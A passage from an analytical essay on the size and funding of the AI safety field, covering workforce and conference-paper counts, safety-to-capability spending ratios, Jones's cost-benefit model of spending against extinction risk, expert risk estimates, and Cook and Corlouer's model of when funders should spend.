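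Some of this gap may reflect hiring between the two counts, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. The analysis covered teams doing research on advanced AI, while a company's safety staff can also include people who filter harmful requests or test a product before its release. Replacing the analysis's company figures with Olson's would raise the technical total to about 900, the lower end of the range suggested above.

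Nobody seems to have published a comparable census for 2026. If the field has kept growing at the rates in the analysis, 21 per cent a year for technical work and 30 per cent for the rest, it now has about 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers. Allowing for the suspected undercount of technical workers would raise the total from about 1,400 to between 1,700 and 2,100. These extrapolations could easily be too low in a year when funding tripled. They also exclude most of the 2,000 or more people expected to complete research fellowships in 2026, many of whom will spend only a few months on safety.

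Funding still seems to be growing much faster than the workforce. The gap will narrow as organisations spend multi-year grants on new staff. But some of the money buys computing power and higher salaries, both of which Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to budget for. Tripling the field's funding is therefore unlikely to triple the research it produces.

Headcounts also leave out the AI agents that increasingly write code and run experiments for researchers, a weakness that will get worse. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. Two teams of ten people may now do very different amounts of work if one can afford far more AI assistance.

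### Research papers

Counting papers picks up many of the people whom a list of safety organisations misses. A group of researchers did this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They took all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract. The model put every paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment
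- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects, such as interpretability or supervising systems more capable than people, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
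| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures already exceed those for all of 2025, and they will rise once NeurIPS papers are added. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS is unlikely to change the percentage much.

Some of the growth is real, and some results from which papers the classifier counts as AI safety. The researchers admit that the boundary between AI safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination and fairness is fuzzy. The classifier also relies only on how authors describe their experiments. If chatbots made it fashionable to present work on language models as safety research, the count would rise faster than the amount of relevant work. The researchers considered scoring papers for their relevance to human extinction,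 but found that language models did this badly and that even people sometimes disagreed.

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. This is the largest group, followed by alignment training, which often improves products too, with 457. Another 298 papers are about making models resist misleading inputs, and 286 are about attacking models to expose their flaws. Monitoring, scheming and control, the subjects at the centre of Hobbhahn's plan, have 53, 34 and 9 papers, or about 4 per cent of the total. The true share is higher, because much of that work appears in reports and blog posts instead of at conferences. Even so, an increase in AI safety papers doesn't mean a matching increase in the work Hobbhahn wants most.

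Most of the growth in published safety research has come from people outside the institutions that the headcount covers and that philanthropists usually fund. Researchers checked the affiliations and acknowledgements in safety papers against a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to the list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check (about 16 per cent) did. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the connections, which is far too few to change the pattern.

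The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition of safety research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, using a classifier trained on articles that staff had labelled by hand. The count deliberately included everything "in the ballpark" of AI safety and security. The conference study found 215 papers between 2019 and 2023. Most of this difference arises because ETO searched the whole academic literature, while the conference study covered three meetings. The percentages are closer, with safety making up about 2 per cent of AI research by ETO's definition and slightly under 1 per cent of the conference papers.

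ETO's data also point to a gap in the headcount's coverage of China. ETO found Chinese authors on 6,772 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, compared with 11,829 for American authors, and Chinese output grew more than five times as fast. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced more than any American university except Carnegie Mellon. Yet the technical part of the 2025 headcount lists only one group in mainland China, with ten people at Peking University. ETO probably undercounts China too, because it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Many of the articles it does count may be about ordinary reliability or security, but it seems unlikely that so few Chinese researchers work on problems that Californian researchers would consider AI safety.

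The number of papers is a poor measure of effort because one paper may take two students a summer and another may take a large team a year. Companies also don't publish everything they learn, and testing an unreleased model or securing its weights may produce no paper.

### What companies spend on AI

Companies spend far more on AI than funders spend on AI safety. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends $2 billion in less than three weeks, which is about as much as philanthropists and the British and American institutes provide for safety in a year. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Philanthropic funding for safety also roughly tripled in 2026, so it has just about kept pace with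 OpenAI's compute spending but is falling behind Anthropic's.

The AI industry as a whole spends even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

Little of that is the cost of making models more capable. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Some of the cloud companies' investment pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Frontier companies also use much of their computing power to answer customers' requests. For this reason, Epoch AI separates research computing from other computing, staff and remaining costs when it breaks down company spending. The figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's spending in a quarter isn't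 broken down this way. It also includes whatever the company spent on safety research, which should be counted as safety spending instead.

The $2 billion also excludes companies' spending on safety. At $600,000 a person for pay and overheads, a plausible figure for such companies in 2023, the 373 employees in Olson's count would cost about $220 million a year. That excludes the computing power they use, which could cost more than their pay and overheads.

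Counts of AI workers also depend on how the work is defined. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. This figure is lower than earlier ones because CSET tried to exclude people who only use AI in other jobs. But it still includes anyone who builds or deploys an AI system, such as an engineer who adapts a model to detect fraud at a bank. Very few of the people counted work on frontier models.

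### What a ratio can and can't prove

Dividing safety effort by AI effort gives whichever impression one wants. All of these comparisons use figures from 2025 or 2026:

| Safety effort | Compared with | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 600 technical workers worldwide | 519,000 AI developers in the US | 0.12% |
| $1.8 billion of philanthropic promises | $700 billion of investment by cloud companies | 0.26% |
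| 373 safety staff at four companies | More than 11,000 staff at those companies | 3.4% |
| $1.8 billion of philanthropic promises | $40 billion, Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on compute | 4.5% |
| 999 conference papers in 2026 | 11,979 conference papers in 2026 | 8.3% |

The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, so someone could quote the top row to alarm an audience, or a company could quote the bottom row to reassure one. The third row is the best guide to priorities inside companies. It is consistent with Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which put safety teams at under 5 per cent of staff in every large company it covered.

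Comparisons over time are also easy to get wrong, because a trend is meaningful only if both sides of the ratio keep the same definition. Aschenbrenner's 2023 figures gave about 1 safety researcher for every 330 people in machine learning, while the top row of the table gives 1 in 865. This difference doesn't show that safety's position has become much worse, since the number of safety researchers doubled in the meantime and the larger group changed from a guess about a research field to an estimate of everyone in the United States who builds AI systems. The conference study comes closest to keeping its definitions constant, because the same model applied the same instructions to every year.

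Safety's share of spending could fall without any increase in danger, even if it were measured perfectly. If a company doubles its data centres to serve twice as many customers, safety's share falls, but the company's models are no more likely to escape its control. Equal spending would also be a strange goal, because safety research and model development cost different amounts. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of hardware, while a researcher studying whether the finished model deceives people doesn't have to pay to train it again.

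The ratio matters more if safety and capability research are in a race. Each advance in capability might create new problems, so that safety researchers must do more merely to keep the risk where it is. In the simplest version, the probability of catastrophe depends only on the ratio of safety spending S to capability spending K:

P = f(S / K)

This is the most favourable assumption for anyone who judges effort by ratios, and a falling ratio would indeed mean rising danger. But it still doesn't reveal the right ratio. With L again the loss from a catastrophe, the cost-benefit condition for the best level of spending becomes

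−f′(S / K) × L / K = 1

Suppose an industry has reached this point, and then both kinds of spending double. The ratio and the risk stay the same, but because K is twice as large, another dollar of safety spending moves the ratio half as far and prevents only 50 cents of expected loss. The same ratio is therefore too high for the larger industry by a cost-benefit standard, unless the loss from a catastrophe has also grown. Whether any actual ratio is too low depends on the shape of f and the size of L, which the counts above don't measure.

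The low ratios do show that society could afford to spend much more on AI safety if the work were worth doing. Ten times the 2026 level of safety funding would still be less than 3 per cent of what the cloud companies are investing. The ratios also make it more plausible that good projects are going unfunded, but the field's absolute size is better evidence of that. A field of 1,000 people has probably left obvious work undone, however many people the AI industry employs.

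The field can also be compared with large projects outside the AI industry. In the discussion of the 2025 headcount, its author used ChatGPT to help collect rough figures for several of them. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 researchers on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. That may be true, but the list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often a few thousand people have not been enough. A commenter accepted that a field of this size might be enough for AI safety but thought it much worse to have too few people than too many. Testing that claim means comparing the harm from each mistake, which requires an estimate of the risk and of how far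 more work would reduce it.

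## How much spending the risk would justify in a cost-benefit calculation

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of death. The US government uses the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which isn't the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by measuring how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

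In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this method to AI, beginning with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones admits that the comparison has many limitations and that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also protecting themselves, but no individual can protect themselves from human extinction on their own.

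The value of a statistical life, here $10 million, gives a more direct estimate. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. But it is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and safety spending may remove only part of it.

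### Jones's model

Jones imagines a representative person who spends part of their income, x, on making AI safer and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which have value V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, and β is a discount that makes the future count slightly less than the present. The best level of spending is again where the last dollar is worth exactly what it costs, and Jones rearranges this condition into

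s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

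For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01, meaning 1 per cent more spending would cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on safety.

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ0 with no safety spending. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, so at least (1 − φ)δ0 remains however much people spend. Each of N people spends x, so total spending is Nx. The constant e is about 2.718, and α determines how quickly the removable part of the risk shrinks as spending grows.

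Nobody has a direct estimate of α, so Jones asks what fraction, ξ, of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety. If T is the number of years until the risk arrives, then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), or very roughly ξT. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part (ξ = 0.5), and ten years remain (T = 10).

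The best budget in this baseline is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Either halving the initial risk or valuing a life at $5 million lowers the best budget to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the budget falls to 5.9 per cent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the remaining time from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probability that society should spend the money. A government also has to set one budget without knowing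 which simulation is closest to reality, and the best single budget may differ from the 8.1 per cent average.

The zeros arise when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

ξT × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is the most people would give to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6 and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

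Jones's results for different deadlines are surprisingly close together:

| Years until the risk arrives | Best share of GDP each year | Total spending, in years of GDP | Risk left, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

A shorter deadline slightly raises the yearly rate of spending because there are fewer years in which to spend, but society spends less in total and removes less of the risk.

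### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

At the value of life that Jones uses, $10 million, these budgets cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. According to slides that Jones presented in August 2025, in the baseline case spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. That would cost about $85,000 a person for a reduction worth $25,000. The full baseline budget costs about $134,000 a person over ten years and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

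The mismatch arises because, in the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones weighs the benefit of ten years' spending against the sacrifice of one. He adds up all ten years' spending to work out how much risk it removes, but compares the value of a life with a single year's consumption to work out the cost. The same fault makes the condition for spending nothing depend on T, the number of years remaining. It shouldn't, because a dollar removes the same amount of risk in this model whether 5 or 20 years remain.

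If one counts the cost in all ten years and changes nothing else, the best budget for a 1 per cent risk is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4 per cent. The best budget is about 8 per cent of GDP a year for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk, so Jones's headline figure is right for a risk ten times as large as the one he assumed. With the same correction, more than four-fifths of his random simulations would probably give a budget of zero.

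The deadline also matters more after the correction. For a 10 per cent risk, the best budget is about 28 per cent of GDP a year with five years left, 16 per cent with ten and 6 per cent with twenty. These budgets total 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2 times annual GDP, so a nearer deadline mainly means spending a similar amount in less time. Both versions of the calculation assume that money works equally well however fast people spend it. This assumption is doubtful for research, and it makes rapid spending look better than it is.

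Jones's lower bound of 1.8 per cent needs the same correction. An elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent justify spending 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per American, over ten years. For 340 million people, that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year. This annual sum is about 0.1 per cent of GDP, but 17 times the roughly $2 billion that philanthropists and the British and American institutes will provide in 2026.

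The same 1 per cent risk justifies $34 billion a year in one calculation and nothing in the other because they differ in how much risk the first few billion dollars remove. The first calculation assumes a constant elasticity, so early spending removes far more risk than later spending. On Jones's curve, the thousandth billion dollars removes about 98 per cent as much risk as the first. Real funders would presumably start with the best projects, so this curve probably underestimates what a small budget can do, and its corrected answer of zero is weak evidence against spending $34 billion a year.

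### Estimates of the risk

The justified budget depends heavily on the size of the risk. The corrected baseline gives a budget of zero for a 1 per cent risk and nearly a sixth of GDP for a 10 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 per cent. But the survey questions covered the next hundred years or set no time limit, while Jones needs the risk over about a decade.

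The answers may also be biased. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists several possible causes, including the framing of the questions and people's tendency to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. Lashkari also quotes a former president of the main American association of AI researchers complaining that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. In an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly.

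Forecasters tend to give lower numbers. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They have little incentive to predict extinction, because they could not be rewarded if it happened. Superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38 per cent.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of under 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun, 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio and 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton. The three shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent.

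Few of these estimates cover the period Jones needs, but Evan Hubinger's does. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low, so his estimate depends on what future systems will be like. He knows the technology well, but there is no record of past catastrophes to check his judgement against.

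Breaking the risk into steps can show where people disagree. Growiec and Prettner use

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

where p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p2 the chance that it then takes over. The chance that its goals are wrong from the start is p3. If they start out right, p4 is the chance that the AI can't correct them when circumstances change. Setting all four to 50 per cent gives a total of 19 per cent. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, expects a takeover with 80 per cent probability and puts the other two chances at 10 per cent gets 15 per cent. These two people would agree on the overall danger but want to fund different work. The formula doesn't make the total any more reliable, because Growiec and Prettner chose the components themselves to match totals that experts had already given.

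A planner can still act on such guesses. Because the benefit of a safety project is roughly proportional to the risk, a planner who doesn't know which estimate to trust can use a weighted average. For example, giving a quarter of the weight to an estimate of 10 per cent and the rest to an estimate of 0.1 per cent produces a risk of about 2.6 per cent, just above the point at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected baseline. But the weights are also guesses, and moderate changes to them would put the risk below that point.

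### Why future generations need not count

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but Jones's baseline gives them no weight. When he adds a future population as large as today's, the optimal budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. With trillions of future people, the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments shouldn't rely on the argument that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters don't believe this, and a democratic government couldn't impose extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify much more spending by counting only the people alive today.

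They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, these combine to 1.85 per cent for the next ten years. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within a decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

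Shulman and Thornley propose precautions that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. It is worth $646 billion even at a low value of $7 million per life and after a heavy discount because the benefit comes later. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

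Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger than Jones's because they compare the whole cost with the whole benefit and name things the government could buy. But most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, through vaccines, protective equipment and a network for detecting new pathogens. Only up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, would go to AI safety and governance. Philanthropists alone will probably promise more than $1 billion in 2026.

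The paper's method values each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe at $646 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety would be justified if it lowered that chance by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The paper doesn't estimate how much AI safety work would lower it. Its 0.1-point reduction is a judgement about the whole package, and the parts that deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons may account for nearly all of it.

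### The price of removing the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that AI stays safe. Starting from the moment when AI takes over, they compare two futures with the same rapid economic growth. In one, the AI is certain to stay safe. In the other, there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and, if people survive that, a 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later. They find that people would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year to live in the safe future. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the figure is about 25 per cent.

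They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. But their figures are what people would pay for a complete guarantee of safety, which nobody can offer. The calculation has no equivalent of Jones's α or ξ, so it can't show whether a real research budget is too small.

The figures also apply only if a takeover happens. Growiec and Prettner link the two 1 per cent risks to LeCun's very low estimate, but to reproduce that estimate they also have to assume only a 1 per cent chance that transformative AI would take over. Someone who agreed with LeCun would therefore pay much less than 10 per cent of consumption today.

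A very low subsistence level, the point below which people die, also inflates their results. The published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If the true ratio were 50, the low end of their range would fall from 12 per cent of consumption to about 5 per cent.

### What a dollar buys

In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend thousands of times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. A commenter asked how much risk each dollar would remove. Jones has a term for this, but he chose its value without evidence from safety research. The commenter added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some of them are right, more money for the wrong projects would raise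 the risk, a possibility that Jones's curve excludes.

Jones can reply that safety work needs only a small effect to be worthwhile. In his August 2025 slides, he suggests that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of US GDP, is "straightforward to justify". At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so ten years of that spending would pay for itself if it cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.97 per cent. Many researchers would expect $1 trillion to achieve more than that, but that expectation isn't based on measurements. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than a budget of 15.8 per cent of GDP.

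A large risk justifies large spending only if there is something worth spending the money on. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. If that is right, the cost of safety is the AI that people would have to do without, and a larger research budget wouldn't solve the problem. Gans's claim is too strong, since companies can also spend money on monitoring and security. Lashkari argues more plausibly that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so Jones can't cleanly separate the cost of safety from the cost of slower progress.

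Uncertainty about the probabilities can justify either more spending or none. Lashkari notes that a cautious planner might prepare for the worst plausible case. If only the size of the risk is uncertain, this favours a larger budget. But the worst case could also be that safety research doesn't work, and a planner preparing for that would spend nothing on it.

Governments pay less per life for protection from extinction than the usual value of a life. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines US spending on asteroid defence. About $3 billion lowered the chance that an asteroid would destroy the US population over ten years by roughly 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $750,000 per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

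One explanation is that voters care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Another is that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also points out that other countries benefit when the United States deflects an asteroid, and the same would be true if it made AI safer. Each government therefore has a reason to let another one pay. This may explain why spending is low, but it doesn't justify keeping it low. Shulman and Thornley calculate that a programme can be worth its cost to Americans even if they pay for all of it.

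Philanthropists can choose between funding AI safety and funding charities that save lives directly. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the value Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following government practice, which is a fair defence of a paper about public spending. At $5,000 a life, saving the world's 8 billion people would cost $40 trillion, so a further $1 billion for AI safety would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 40,000 to match GiveWell's charities. For the US government, a reduction of only 1 in 3.4 million would justify the same sum. A donor could accept a reduction smaller than 1 in 40,000 if the charities ran out of ways to save lives at that price, or if the donor also cared about future generations.

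## How an earlier arrival date changes the best rate of spending

A donor who has decided to fund AI safety must also decide when to give the money. Money given now pays for work that could be useful whenever AGI arrives. If the donor invests it instead, it will probably pay for more work in ten years, and by then people may know better which work is useful. But if AGI arrives in five years, the invested money will not have paid for any safety work before then.

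A simple rule captures part of this choice. Let r be the yearly return on investments and h the chance that AGI arrives within the year. Ignoring diminishing returns, saving a dollar for a year is better than spending it today if

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

Suppose shares return 8.5 per cent a year. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly 3.5 to 7 per cent a year. The left-hand side is then between 1.01 and 1.05, which slightly favours saving. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 per cent, or over 20 per cent a year, which lowers the left-hand side to about 0.86 and clearly favours spending. Both forecasts cover only an intelligence explosion, so adding the chance that AGI arrives more gradually would strengthen the case for spending.

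The best projects get funded first, so each further dollar buys less. For that reason, few donors should follow the rule literally, which would mean spending either everything or nothing this year. A useful model has to weigh these diminishing returns against the interest on savings and the risk of being too late.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to work out the best rate of spending. It models a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save the money or spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, through personal connections or laws. Together, research and influence determine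 how prepared the world is when AGI arrives.

A simplified version leaves out influence and needs only three equations:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R0)))

In the first equation, the stock of money, M, grows with interest at rate r and shrinks by x, the amount spent each year. In the second, spending adds to the stock of research, R, with diminishing returns because η is less than 1. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, which means that doubling the yearly budget produces only 23 per cent more research. The third equation gives the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, where R0 is the amount of research that gives an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Additional research raises the chance a great deal in the middle of the curve but little at either end.

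Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. The best spending schedule maximizes this total.

If the funder did know that AGI was exactly T years away, the problem would be easy to solve by hand. More research always helps, so the funder would simply maximise the stock of research in year T. Spending should start at

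x(0) = M(0) × g / (e^(gT) − 1), where g = rη / (1 − η)

and then rise at a rate of r / (1 − η) a year. With 10 per cent interest and η at 0.3, the funder should begin by spending about 3 per cent of the money a year if AGI is twenty years away, 8 per cent if it is ten years away and 23 per cent if it is four years away. In each case spending should then rise by about 14 per cent a year. A nearer date raises the rate mainly because the money has to last for fewer years.

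The full model makes the date uncertain and adds influence, which fades quickly. Half of it is gone in about 2.8 years, and it becomes more expensive as more groups compete to shape AI. The funder starts with $4 billion, which at first grows by 20 per cent a year. Cook and Corlouer also vary how hard it is to make AGI safe. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25 per cent for an easy problem, 10 per cent for a medium one and 4 per cent for a hard one. A computer search then gives these average rates of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital each year:

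| Median date of AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

(Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard problem in different places, hence the ranges.)

A nearer date calls for faster spending at every level of difficulty. But a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder facing a hard problem with decades left can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years gives it little time to grow.

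The benefit of getting the schedule right also depends on the date. Compared with spending 4 per cent of capital a year forever, the best schedule for a 2030 median raises the chance of success by 38 per cent for an easy problem, 39 per cent for a medium one and 12 per cent for a hard one. For a 2050 median, the gains are 12, 12 and less than 2 per cent. These are relative gains, so a 12 per cent gain would raise a 5 per cent chance of success only to 5.6 per cent. Of the cases in the table, the hard problem with a 2030 median justifies the fastest spending, even though that spending achieves fairly little.

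### What funders have spent since 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year on AI safety. Coefficient Giving had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion to give away. If a sixth of that money was meant for AI, the $80 million was less than 3 per cent of that sixth. Even someone who expected AGI in 2050 should have wanted a higher rate of spending.

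Saving then turned out badly for one large donor. Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion on an estimate that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had $32.3 billion between them. More than half of that, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published their model.

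Coefficient's yearly commitments to AI safety have since risen more than twelvefold, to over $1 billion in 2026, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. Nobody seems to publish the share of capital that funders now spend each year, so it is much less clear whether that share is large enough. If Coefficient still had $17.8 billion and still meant a sixth of it for AI, $1 billion a year would be 34 per cent of that sixth, about what the model suggests if the problem is hard and the median arrival date is 2030. But AI safety now receives about half of what Coefficient gives away, and if half the capital is also meant for AI, the rate is only 11 per cent.

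New fortunes may lower the rate of spending again. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Most of it will probably go to other causes. But if a tenth, or $37 billion, were meant for AI safety, this year's $1.8 billion from all the field's funders would be less than 5 per cent of that sum alone.

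A richer field should also spend a larger share of its money. When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder in their model ten times as much starting money, the best schedule was considerably faster, because the funder could afford to reach the steep part of the curve immediately. With a tenth of the money, saving was better. Funders who have become much wealthier since 2022 therefore have a reason to spend at a higher rate even if their timelines haven't changed.

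### What it costs to rush

Diminishing returns make it expensive to do ten years' work in four. Measure money in billions of dollars, keep η at 0.3 and ignore interest. A funder who spreads $4 billion evenly over ten years spends 0.4 a year and produces

10 × 0.4^0.3 = 7.6 units of research

If the funder spends the same $4 billion over four years, the result is

4 × 1^0.3 = 4 units

To produce 7.6 units in four years, the funder would have to spend about $8.5 billion a year, or $34 billion in total. The last dollar of this four-year programme would buy about an eighth as much research as the last dollar of the ten-year one.

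A budget B spread evenly over T years produces B^η × T^(1−η) units of research. If η is 0.3, producing the same amount of research in half the time takes about five times the total budget. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the logarithmic guess based on software projects would suggest.

The example strongly supports starting early. If the funder expects AGI in ten years and waits six years before spending anything, the funder's money would have to grow by about 43 per cent a year during the wait to catch up with someone who started at once.

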